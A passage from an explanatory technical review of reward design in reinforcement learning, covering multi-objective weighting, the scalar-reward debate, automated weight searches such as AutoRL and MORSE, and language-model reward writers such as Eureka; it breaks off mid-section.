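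Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with procrastination. Each day an agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 that it discounts at 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 that it discounts at 0.9. Adding the two returns gives these values:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
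| Play once, then work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day, the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. The theorem assumes that each objective and the combined preference follow the usual rules of expected utility, and that the combined preference ranks two options equally whenever every objective does. It also assumes dynamic consistency, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. A plan made today weights the two objectives at the next step by w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. If the next step uses w₁ and w₂ again, the ratio between the weights changes unless the discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ are equal. So no fixed weights can satisfy the assumptions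 for every pair of objectives with different discount factors.

The remedy is to multiply each weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one day of play, the weights on play and work are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing for another day and then working is now worth 2.68, while working from now on is worth 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned. The agent has to store only one extra number per objective.

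Pitis acknowledges a drawback to this consistency. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, after a hundred steps the weight on speed has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of the weight on goodwill, so the agent's initial preferences control everything that follows. Pitis proposes a compromise that gradually mixes the current preferences back into the weights. In one example, the agent slowly comes to value an occasional day off. Under a version of this rule, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105, compared with a maximum of 3.200.

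Designers usually avoid this problem by using one discount factor for every reward term. This makes fixed weights consistent, but it also discounts future comfort, fuel and safety at the same rate, even if the designer would prefer different rates.

### Principals with different beliefs

An agent may also act for several people or organisations, known as its principals, who disagree about what will happen. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

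Sharing the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement in advance. Fixed weights cannot produce it. If either person has more than two thirds of the weight, that person gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If both have less than two thirds, the robot always shares it.

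The solution is to multiply each principal's weight by the probability that the principal had given to what the robot then observes. Suppose the weights start out equal, at 0.5 each, and Alice had given the observation a probability of 75% and Bob 25%:

- Alice: 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375
- Bob: 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125

The ratio of the principals' weights is now 3:1, and a second observation of the same kind would make it 9:1. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but here it changes how much each principal's interests count. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal, judged by each principal's own beliefs, exactly when it follows this rule from some starting weights. If the principals share the same beliefs, the ratio never changes and fixed weights are enough. This special case is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

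The rule amounts to settling a bet, which can leave both sides worse off. If the cake is in fact equally likely to be red or green, each of them gets 15 on average, compared with 20 from sharing. Pitis similarly objects that when the agent knows more than its principals, acting on their separate beliefs produces a worse result for the group, so it would be better to bring the beliefs together first. Critch and Russell assume that the principals already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They also note that the loser must be willing to honour the agreement afterwards.

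### Whether one scalar reward is enough

Multipliers, different discount factors and different beliefs all lead to weights that depend on what has already happened. Researchers disagree about whether such cases count against the use of a single reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities. They hold that their scalar reward, a single number, can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that solving the general problem of maximising it will also solve special cases such as multi-objective learning.

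Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the general case is a vector with one number for each objective, since a scalar is just a vector of length one. They agree that a scalar reward can produce some abilities, such as imitation. But they point out that weighted sums miss options in dents in the trade-off frontier (a problem mainly for agents that cannot randomise), and that no scalar can represent certain preferences, such as lexicographic priority.

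Under lexicographic, or strict, priority, the owner ranks policies by the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. No finite weight on the first objective ranks every pair of policies the same way. Suppose safety has strict priority over speed, and a weighted sum gives safety a weight of 1,000 and speed a weight of 1. B scores 4 for both. A mixture of A and C that races on 60.01% of trips scores 3.999 for safety and 6.001 for speed. Strict priority puts B ahead, but the weighted sum gives B 4,004 and the mixture 4,005.001. The weighted sum still picks the right overall winner, because C comes first under both rules.

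In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define a task as a ranking of all policies, because training rarely finds the best one and so the reward must also rank the others correctly. They prove that if any Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, reproduces a ranking based on several returns, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does so too. Apart from trivial cases, this means that no Markovian reward can express strict priority, hard limits or a ranking of policies by their worst return.

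However, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if a task means only a single deterministic policy, there is always some reward that makes that policy optimal. A reward for each action that B takes would make the robot learn B, even though no weights on speed and safety select it. But the designer would need to know B's actions beforehand, which defeats the purpose of training. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) studies three other definitions of a task and finds that each includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express. It also gives efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does.

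Skalse and Abate also contradict the claim about risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no other Markovian reward can encode this kind of caution for every possible sequence of events.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask instead what conditions a goal must meet for one reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. Four of their five conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility. Completeness requires that every pair of options can be compared, and transitivity rules out cycles. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion,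 does not change which is preferred. Continuity requires that some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as one in between. The fifth condition requires that adding the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor, which can depend on the step but not on the futures.

They prove that a Markovian reward can express the goal if and only if all five conditions hold, and they provide a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. The earlier examples each break a condition:

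- Hard limits break independence. An owner who requires an average safety score of 5 prefers C to A, so independence says that C must also beat a half-and-half mixture of the two. But the owner prefers the mixture, which meets the limit and is faster.
- Strict priority breaks continuity. A mixture with 40% C and 60% A matches B's safety score and beats it on speed, and a mixture with any less of C loses on safety. No mixture is exactly as good as B.
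- Different discount factors break the condition about time.

The cake example lies outside the theorem, because the conditions take the probabilities as given, and those are what Alice and Bob disagree about.

If the reward can depend on the whole history, the first four conditions are enough. Bowling and colleagues construct such a reward by giving the agent, after each step, the change in the utility of the history so far. For example, the delivery robot could receive the lower of its speed and safety scores at the end of each trip. B would then receive 4, while A, C and a coin toss between A and C would all receive 0. This reward is a single number and makes the compromise the best option, but it is not a weighted sum of the two scores, and the robot has to keep track of both during the trip.

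The two sides partly mean different things by a goal. The theorem by Bowling and colleagues concerns preferences about histories, whereas Skalse and Abate rank policies by their average returns and do not allow the reward to use memory. Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument that depends on neither theorem. An agent that receives only the total reward cannot tell which objective produced it, so it has to learn again when its owner's priorities change, but one that receives each objective separately can learn about all of them in advance and adapt almost immediately.

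## Experiments that search for weights by training many agents

Even when a weighted sum can express the goal well enough, someone has to find the weights. AutoRL trains agents with many different sets of weights and scores each agent on an outer objective, which for the delivery robot might be the share of parcels that arrive within half an hour.

Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, describe two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary training, which looks for the policy with the highest return under the current reward. The outer loop looks for the settings whose trained policy does best on the outer objective. When those settings are reward weights, the outer loop's task is to

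choose w to maximise O(π_w)

Here π_w is the policy that training produces with the weights w, and O is the outer objective. The agent never receives O as a reward, so O can be something that only makes sense across many episodes, such as a hard limit on an average. But the search can return only policies that some weights produce, so it cannot reliably find a compromise in a dent in the Pareto front, even if that compromise scores best on O.

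### Google's AutoRL

At Google, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, built a search of this kind for robot navigation and gave it the same name as the wider field. It works as follows:

1. Propose a set of weights. The first 100 sets are random.
2. Train an agent from scratch with those weights.
3. Score the finished agent on the outer objective.
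4. Add the weights and the score to a record, and update the search model.
5. Use the model to propose new weights, and repeat until 1,000 agents have finished training. Keep the weights with the highest score.

The search model was CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud and then shifts and reshapes the cloud towards the candidates that scored well. It needs only the scores, with no formula for how the weights affect behaviour. (Other methods follow a gradient or ask a language model for proposals.)

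Chiang and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot for two tasks. In the point-to-point task, the robot had to reach a nearby goal, and the outer objective was the probability of arriving. In the path-following task, it had to visit a series of waypoints, and the outer objective was the share it reached. Neither objective counted collisions directly. The reward had six terms in the first task and four in the second.

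A second search kept the tuned weights fixed and varied the sizes of the neural networks. It scored each agent on its return under the tuned reward, so those weights defined success at this stage.

| Task | Measure | AutoRL | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-to-point | Training objective | 0.90 | 0.54 (hand-tuned) |
| Point-to-point | Success in unseen buildings | 89% | 86.5% (hand-tuned) |
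| Path-following | Training objective | 0.56 | 0.26 (without shaping) |
| Path-following | Success in unseen buildings | 98.7% | 88.3% (hand-tuned) |

The paper's main gains, 26% for point-to-point and 23% for path-following, are over conventional planning methods that do not learn. The point-to-point gain over a hand-tuned learning agent was only 2.5 percentage points in new buildings, although the gap in training had been large. Test episodes lasted longer than the 100 seconds allowed in training, which may have given the hand-tuned agent time to arrive by a roundabout route.

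The hand-tuned agents took roundabout routes and twirled because they kept switching between forward and reverse, while the AutoRL agents drove smoothly forwards. Twirling also lowered the success rate, because the robot's laser scanner covered only 220 degrees and could not detect obstacles behind it. On a real robot, the path-following policy tuned by AutoRL completed three runs of about 80 metres without a collision.

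AutoRL's gains did not come from the weights alone. It also tuned the network sizes and, for path-following, the spacing of the waypoints and how close the robot had to come to each one. Chiang and colleagues say that the path-following agents learned good behaviour only after the search included the two waypoint settings. The published formula for the outer objective also uses these settings, so, as written, the search could change how agents were scored as well as the reward they were trained on.

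Each agent took about 12 hours to train, so training 1,000 agents one after another would take 500 days. With 100 training in parallel, it took 12 days.

### Reading the weights

These are the weights that scored best, rounded and with signs showing their effect on the reward:

| Reward term | Point-to-point | Path-following |
|---|---|---|
| Each time step | −0.446 | −0.035 |
| Each metre from the goal or next waypoint | −0.333 | −0.910 |
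| Collision | −0.120 | −34.158 |
| Turning speed | −0.153 | not used |
| Clearance from obstacles | +0.671 per metre | −4.769 if within 0.53 m |
| Arrival | +16.081 | not used |

The weights penalise a collision about as much as 0.27 time steps in the point-to-point task and about as much as 970 in the path-following task. The robot takes five steps a second, so these penalties are equivalent to about a twentieth of a second and more than three minutes, which is longer than a whole training episode. Both tasks use the same robot, and there is no reason to think that anyone at Google considered collisions thousands of times worse in one task than in the other.

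Part of the difference between the two tasks comes from comparing the collision penalty with the step penalty, which is tiny in the path-following reward because the distance penalty already makes the robot hurry. Comparing the collision penalty with the penalty for a metre of distance instead reduces the gap from about 3,600-fold to about 100-fold.

Other reward terms also discourage collisions. A point-to-point robot that drifts from one metre away from a wall until it touches the wall loses 0.671 per step, more than five times the collision penalty. If a crash ends the episode, the robot also loses its chance of the 16.081 reward for arriving but avoids all later penalties for time and distance, so the printed collision weight is only a small part of the crash's effect on total reward.

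So the ratio does not measure how careful either robot is, but it does show that treating a tuned weight as a measure of how much its term matters can be badly misleading, and that weights tuned for one task may be useless in another with different reward terms.

### Different objectives, different algorithms

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the same kind of search works beyond navigation. They trained four simulated agents: a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker, a humanoid that had to walk and a humanoid that had to stand up from the ground. They trained each with two algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for varied actions. The weights applied to achievement (speed or height), effort, impact and staying alive, though the walker had no impact term.

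Every search used two outer objectives. One was a simple measure, either distance travelled or height reached. The other was the benchmark's standard return, which uses hand-set weights.

With distance as the outer objective, tuning the reward weights made the walking humanoid trained with SAC travel almost six times as far (489% farther) as tuning only the learning settings. The gains on simpler bodies were much smaller. With PPO, tuning the weights beat tuning the learning settings on the walker and the walking humanoid but not on the other two bodies.

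Changing the outer objective changed how the agents moved. In the task where a humanoid had to stand up, the best SAC agent under the standard return got fully to its feet but then repeatedly fell over and stood up again. When the outer objective was height alone, the agent rose steadily to just above kneeling and stayed there.

The height objective was a compromise. It gave partial credit to agents that got partway up, but it also rewarded agents that crouched without standing. A strict test of success would have required a height of about 1.4 metres, which few agents reached. Agents that sat up or rose to one knee would have scored zero, the same as agents that lay on the floor, so the search would have had almost no information for choosing between weights.

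Changing only the learning algorithm also changed the best weights. When the walker's outer objective was distance, which placed no value on saving effort, the best weight on effort was 2.1 times the weight on speed with SAC but only 0.07 times with PPO. The two ratios differ by a factor of about 30.

### The optimal reward problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto called the question behind these results the optimal reward problem. The problem is to find the reward that will make an agent with particular limitations do best on the designer's real objective. If the agent could learn perfectly, no reward would work better than that objective itself, provided that a reward can express it. For a limited agent, a different reward can produce better results.

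For example, suppose the delivery robot can save half a second by squeezing between two market stalls. One squeeze in 200 ends in a collision, which the owner considers as bad as a 200-second delay. Collisions therefore add the equivalent of one second per squeeze on average, which is more than the half second saved, so the robot should go round.

If training includes only 50 squeezes, the chance that none of them ends in a collision is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. So in most training runs the robot saves half a second per squeeze, never collides, and learns to squeeze. A one-second penalty for passing close to a stall fixes this because it applies to every squeeze.

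The robot is penalised for passing close to stalls because it has too little experience to learn about rare collisions. The owner does not care about closeness itself, and with enough training the penalty would be unnecessary. In a street where squeezing past stalls is safe, the same penalty would make the robot waste half a second at each one.

The weights chosen by a search are those that helped one learner, with one training budget, do well on one measure. A heavy penalty on effort, for example, may have helped only because it stopped the walker from thrashing about while it learned. Unlike the shaping rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell described, such penalties can change which policy is best, so a stronger learner given the same reward may find a high-scoring policy that the weaker one never reached.

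### Rewards that evolve during training

Google's search starts every agent from scratch, whereas population-based training runs a group of agents in parallel and lets the weaker ones copy the stronger ones during training. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used this method for Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game *Quake III Arena* in which two teams try to steal each other's flags.

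The outer objective was winning. A five-minute game contains 4,500 actions per player, and agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing. The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag, so each of the 30 agents had its own weights for 13 types of scoring event. Its total reward was the weighted sum of how often each event happened.

The program occasionally compared two agents from the population. If one had a clearly lower estimated chance of winning, it copied the other's network, rewards and learning settings. Each copied reward then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down. An agent played at least 1,000 games between such changes.

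The resulting agents became much stronger than strong human players, while agents trained with the game's own points levelled off below them. The evolved agents also had a different network design and a wider range of training partners, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rewards. But it shows that an agent can become an excellent player even when the weights in its reward sum change throughout training.

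This also makes the final weights harder to interpret. An agent might learn to find the flag under one set of rewards and to defend its base under another, so training a new agent with only the final set might not produce the same player. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches for the sequence of weights itself. It uses 15 numbers in all to describe the schedules for three reward terms, and scores each finished agent on the task reward alone.

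*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a population of eight to tune learning settings for language models. In one experiment, the population ended up split between two learning objectives, with six members using one and two using the other.

### Tuning the weights and the learner together

If the best reward weights depend on the learner's settings, tuning the weights and settings separately may miss the best combination. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) tested this on four tasks in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*. They first studied a simulated moon lander, using grids that paired 100 values of a reward weight with 100 values of a learning setting and training ten agents for each pair. The best weight on distance to the landing pad depended strongly on the learning settings, sometimes with sharp boundaries between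 success and failure. The weight on tilting hardly mattered, and its best value was mostly near zero.

They then compared searches over the weights alone, the learning settings alone, and both together. The table shows median scores on the outer objective, which was distance for the walking bodies and dirt removed for Wipe, a task in which a robot arm cleans a tabletop.

| Task and algorithm | Defaults | Weights only | Learning settings only | Both |
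|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Tuning both the weights and the learning settings was best, or close to it, in every row. Tuning the weights alone helped much less on Wipe and not at all on the ant. On the humanoid with SAC, tuning the weights beat tuning the learning settings by about 8%, far below 489%. The two studies used different simulators and training lengths, so the figures are not directly comparable, but 489% is a poor guide to what weight tuning usually achieves.

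Dierkes and colleagues also tried picking the weights at random and using a proper search only for the learning settings. This scored 5,913 on the humanoid with SAC and 134 on Wipe, only slightly below the full search. Much of the benefit may therefore come from trying a reasonable range of weights rather than from the method used to choose them.

Their search also used less compute than Google's. It gave most candidates a short training run and continued only with the promising ones, using as much compute in total as 133 full runs for PPO or 80 for SAC. This still took 4 to 120 hours, depending on the task. Short runs can also be misleading, because the weights that help an agent learn quickly do not always produce the best agent in the end. *EvoNav* (2026) goes further and screens rewards for robot navigation with tests that need little compute before any substantial training, and *Beyond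 Scripted Search* (2026) lets a language model train a fixed number of candidates.

### Lucky winners

Two agents trained with identical weights can turn out very differently. Parker-Holder and colleagues warn that even a perfect set-up sometimes fails completely, which makes the scores in the outer loop unreliable. A search that picks the weights with the highest of many noisy scores will tend to pick weights that scored well partly by chance.

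Luck can greatly inflate the best score in a search. Suppose 1,000 sets of weights are all equally good, with an average score of 70, and luck gives the scores a standard deviation of 5. The best of the 1,000 will score about 86 on average. If the search trains three agents per set and averages their scores, the best will still score about 79.

Dierkes and colleagues averaged three training runs, then trained ten new agents with the winning settings to get the scores they reported. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules* starts every candidate's training from the same random seed, which makes the comparison repeatable but can favour schedules that suit that seed.

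For Google's robots, the buildings that the agents had never seen were a fair test of the final policies but not of the weights, because a good policy can come from a lucky run. The second search trained many more agents with the winning weights and different network sizes, and fewer of them failed than in the first search. The path-following weights were therefore probably good, though other sets may have been just as good.

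### Goals that the outer objective omits

Automating the search does not settle how much one goal should count against another. It moves that decision into the outer objective. Take three of the delivery robot's policies from the start:

| Policy | Minutes | Jolts | Close passes | Close-pass weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 10 | 6 | 2 | Below 1.5 |
| Even | 12 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
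| Careful | 16 | 2 | 0 | Above 2.5 |

The last column assumes weights of 1 per minute and 0.5 per jolt. If the outer objective is the average delivery time, the search will return a close-pass weight below 1.5, and the robot will brush past pedestrians. Nobody chose to give pedestrians such a low priority; it happens because the outer objective does not include them.

Suppose the owner adds them, counting each close pass as three minutes of delay. Brisk and Careful then score 16 each and Even scores 15, so Even wins. The search will return a weight between 1.5 and 2.5. Training with the owner's figure of 3 would have selected Careful, because the training reward includes jolts and the outer objective does not. The tuned weight therefore leads to the right policy but does not represent the owner's trade-off.

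A goal left out of the outer objective can still be met. Google's robots drove smoothly even though their outer objective didn't include smooth driving, because twirling made them less likely to arrive. Results for the cleaning arm were more mixed. Its outer objective counted only the dirt removed, while its reward also penalised pressing too hard and driving the arm into its limits. Compared with the defaults, the best weights that Dierkes and colleagues found made the penalty for hitting a limit about five times larger relative to the reward for dirt, and the penalty for force almost two thirds smaller. A plausible reason is that hitting a limit interrupts the cleaning and pressing hard does not. An owner whose table scratches easily would want a larger penalty for force.

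Dierkes and colleagues also scored the tuned arms on the task's default reward. Tuning the weights alone raised the amount of dirt removed from 101 to 108 but lowered the default reward from 108 to 77. They traced the discrepancy to the default reward, which an arm could increase by leaving some dirt and staying in contact with the table instead of finishing quickly. Most of the lost reward was probably not worth keeping, but the total alone doesn't show whether the arm also pressed harder.

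The same study also added consistency, which an average score does not measure, to the outer objective. A search for a high average alone can return an agent that is often excellent and sometimes terrible. For the humanoid trained with SAC, subtracting the standard deviation of the score from its average cut the variation from 12% of the average to 1% and slightly raised the average. The change did not help on Wipe, where results were already steady.

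Even winning is an incomplete objective. Two professional game testers studied the routes that the Capture the Flag agents preferred on one complicated map. After six hours of practice, the testers could consistently beat the agents by avoiding those routes. Evolution had selected agents for beating one another on maps that changed every game, so there was little selection pressure to be unpredictable on a map that an opponent could study.

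*Habitats* (2026) evolves a population of reward functions without a single fixed outer objective. It trains a policy for each reward and tests every policy under every reward. A reward survives only if its own policy does best on it and also beats a policy that acts at random. This rule still favours some rewards over others, and it doesn't consider what a person might want.

Adding a goal to the outer objective is sometimes not enough, because tuning the weights can only rebalance terms already in the reward. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tuned the weights of racing rewards written by a language model and found that this fixed some poor rewards but not others.

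A spacecraft docking project had the same limitation. In a progress report on their MMEDR-Autonomous framework, Banker, Wozniak and colleagues (2026) describe an automatic search that used the number of successful dockings in the last 50 training episodes as its outer objective. The settings they list include learning rates and network design but not reward weights, so the study is evidence about outer objectives more than about weights. The best agents docked in 47 of the 50 episodes. At this stage, however, reaching the target at any speed counted as docking, and the agent could not observe its own speed.

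No choice of weights could have taught that agent to arrive gently. When Banker and colleagues made contact speed part of the test, they also had to add speed to the agent's observations and add a new term to the reward. A penalty for arriving too fast failed because agents learned to avoid the place where they received it. A bonus for moving slowly near the target worked once training started from 3 metres away instead of 10, and several designs then docked safely in all five test attempts. As written, the bonus grows without limit as the speed approaches zero, so with a large enough weight, a spacecraft would get more reward by hovering beside the target than by docking. An outer objective that counts dockings would give that spacecraft a score of zero.

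## Experiments that adjust weights during training or let a language model propose them

Google's search trained 1,000 agents and kept a single score from each. Later methods are designed to train fewer agents, either by adjusting the weights while an agent is learning or by using a language model to propose better weights from the training results.

### Passing a gradient through training

Adjusting weights during training uses the same two loops as Google's search, but the outer loop steps in every so often while the agent is still learning, and changes the weights in the direction that should raise the outer objective. Researchers call this bilevel optimisation:

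choose w to maximise O(θ_w), where θ_w maximises G(θ, w)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters (in a neural network, its connection strengths), G is the weighted return and O is the outer objective. The weights affect O only through the policy, so the gradient has two factors:

dO/dw = dO/dθ × dθ/dw

The first factor is the change in the outer objective when the policy changes slightly. Ordinary reinforcement learning already estimates gradients of this kind. The second factor is the change in the trained policy when the weights change slightly.

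Suppose the delivery robot has a single parameter, its speed v. Its weighted return is G = v − w·v²/2, where the second term penalises jolts, and the outer objective is the owner's profit, O = 4v − v². For a given weight w, training finds the speed that maximises G, which is v = 1/w. At w = 1, the robot drives at speed 1. At that point, profit rises with speed at a rate of 2, and speed falls with w at a rate of 1. The gradient of profit with respect to w is therefore 2 × (−1) = −2, so the outer loop should lower the weight. Lowering it to 0.9 raises the profit from 3 to about 3.21. The best weight is 0.5, which gives a profit of 4.

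No formula like 1/w exists for a neural network, but there is a way round this. When training has converged, the gradient of G with respect to θ is zero. If the weights change a little, the parameters must move until that gradient is zero again, which gives

dθ/dw = −H⁻¹A

H measures how the gradient of G changes with the parameters, and A measures how that gradient changes with the weights. In the robot example, both are −1. A network with a million parameters would have an H with a trillion entries, so practical methods never write it out. They approximate the effect of its inverse with a few terms of a series.

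The idea of climbing such a gradient goes back to *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010). The agents planned a few steps ahead using a model of the world. As they gained experience, the algorithm changed only the agent's own reward, adjusting it to increase the designer's reward. In one test, a simulated bird foraged for worms, and the designer's reward was the number of worms eaten. Sorg, Singh and Lewis proved that the method converges, typically to a local optimum. It worked only for agents that plan, as Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) note in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, which extended the approach to agents that learn a policy.

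*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) used the −H⁻¹A formula in a method called Barfi, which combines the designer's main reward with a heuristic bonus and learns weights that can differ from state to state. In a pole-balancing test with a bonus for copying a policy known to be bad, an agent that simply added the bonus to the main reward scored 9 out of 500, while Barfi scored 476. When the bonus was helpful, Barfi scored slightly lower than simple addition, 487 against 499. In a grid world with a misleading bonus for entering the central square, Barfi learned to penalise that square.

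They also found that, in policy-gradient methods, the safe hints of Ng, Harada and Russell leave the average update unchanged but can make individual updates noisier. The hints may therefore slow learning, even though they cannot change the best policy.

### Where the gradient goes wrong

Many bilevel methods follow the effect of a weight change through only one or a few policy updates, so a penalty that slows the robot's early progress but eventually makes it drive better will look like a mistake. Barfi's formula avoids this problem by describing the end of training, but it holds only if training has converged.

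Noise is a separate problem, and a yes-or-no outer objective makes it worse. If the robot delivers on time in 1% of trips, a batch of 100 trips has a 37% chance of containing no successes, in which case the estimated gradient is zero whatever the weights are.

Even an exact gradient describes only the effect of small changes in the weights. In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, a robot that always races at a speed weight of 0.7 would still race at 0.69 or 0.71. The gradient at 0.7 is therefore zero, and it doesn't show that a much lower weight would make the robot creep.

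### MORSE

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this last problem by adding jumps. In its method, MORSE, a person supplies a success test, applied at the end of each episode, and a set of heuristic rewards, applied at each step. The test might require a robot to cover 2 metres in 10 seconds without exceeding 45 newton-metres of torque, while the heuristics reward speed and penalise large movements. A small network sets the weights on the heuristics, which can vary by state.

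The first experiment used the gradient alone on a harder version of pole balancing, in which the cart also had to move to the right. The best weights found by grid search succeeded about half the time. Over ten trials, gradient updates reached 30% success, and resetting the weight network after every five updates raised this to 50%.

To see why resetting helped, they trained a simulated walker with about 100 random sets of weights and plotted success against the weights. The surface had many separate peaks, where a gradient method can get stuck. However, some of the peaks and dips may be due to lucky or unlucky training runs.

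MORSE therefore follows the gradient until progress stalls, and then may jump:

1. It explores with probability 1 − P, where P is the current success rate, so a policy that always succeeds stays put.
2. It draws random candidate weights and favours those least like the weights it has already tried. To measure this, it trains one network to imitate another, fixed network on the weights already used. The imitation is poor, and the novelty score high, for unfamiliar weights.
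3. It restarts the policy network and the last layer of the network that estimates returns, so that old habits do not constrain the new policy.

A test without any reinforcement learning isolated the outer loop. The task was to find the highest point on 30 artificial surfaces within 100 steps, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Method | Spiky surfaces | Smooth surfaces | Random-network surfaces | Average |
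|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Jump after every ten updates | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| MORSE, new weights chosen at random | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| MORSE | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Jumping on a fixed schedule was worse than never jumping, because it abandoned good weights. The timing of jumps mattered most. Choosing unfamiliar weights rather than random ones added 0.03 on average, which is small compared with standard deviations of around 0.3.

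The main experiments covered eight robot tasks with two to nine reward terms each: three simulated running bodies, a quadcopter, a four-legged robot with either two or nine terms, and an arm that reached for a target or lifted a cube. The baselines were a gradient-only method equivalent to Barfi and an "oracle" trained on fixed weights that experts had tuned by hand. Over eight random seeds, MORSE beat the gradient-only method on every task and came close to the oracle. The paper plots these results as curves, without a table of final scores. Widening the allowed weights on the running bodies from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] badly hurt the gradient-only method but not MORSE. MORSE also performed worse without the gradient, so the jumps alone do not explain its results.

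Each run took less than an hour and a half on one graphics card. If the jumps were too close together, MORSE discarded promising weights before the policy had adapted to them, and if they were too far apart, it tried too few weights. In a follow-up, Yuqing Xie's group took the weights from eight MORSE runs on the quadcopter and trained new policies from scratch, varying the mass and starting position at random. The new policies did about as well as policies trained on the oracle's weights, which suggests that MORSE's weights were useful beyond the runs that found them.

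The comparison with the oracle is not fully independent. Yuqing Xie and colleagues set the limits in the success tests by training a policy on the hand-tuned weights and measuring its behaviour. For the running bodies, they chose limits that this policy would meet more than 90% of the time. The outer objective therefore already reflected the experts' balance before MORSE began.

The tests also covered less than the rewards did. The four-legged robot's reward had nine terms, including torque, tilt and how long its feet stayed in the air, but its success test checked only how well it followed the commanded velocity and how abruptly its actions changed. Two policies could pass equally often even if one strained the motors far more.

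*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a validation score as the outer objective, so that the outer loop favours rewards whose policies also work outside the training environments.

### Language models as designers

MORSE can only reweight the reward terms it is given, but a language model can also write new ones. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, and asked it for a complete reward function, including the weights. They trained an agent on each of 16 candidates, scored the agents with a fitness function (an outer objective), and showed GPT-4 the best candidate with a log of how each reward term had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 more candidates. Each search lasted five rounds, and they ran five independent searches per task, for a total of 400 training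 runs per task.

Eureka reports that its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. That figure seems to include ties, since the detailed results describe 24 of the 29 as matching or exceeding the human reward. The comparison still favoured the humans in one respect, because the learning settings had been tuned for their rewards. On nine of the tasks, showing GPT-4 only the fitness scores instead of the full log lowered the average normalised score by 28.6%.

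Eureka depended on its fitness function as much as Google's search depended on its outer objective. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic log with a person's written comments on a running humanoid. The new agent ran a little slower but more stably, and most of 20 viewers preferred it.

*RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case, in which a humanoid was told to stand behind a package and push it gently to a target. Eureka, running on GPT-5 and selecting by success rate, produced a humanoid that threw the package there. A throw and a push count equally as success, so tuning against that score would not separate them. RDA instead uses GPT-5 to grade videos of each agent on every part of the instruction, and its humanoid pushed the package as asked. Another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, measured how well the policies followed instructions, so selection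 and evaluation relied on similar judges.

### An energy weight 500 times too large

In Eureka, the language model writes the reward terms and their weights in one step. *ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes these separate steps. In its task, simulated vehicles collect data from a network. They must avoid collisions, stay inside the border and collect data before it overflows, while using little energy. GPT-4o writes one reward term per requirement, and a second prompt is used to check each term separately and correct its code.

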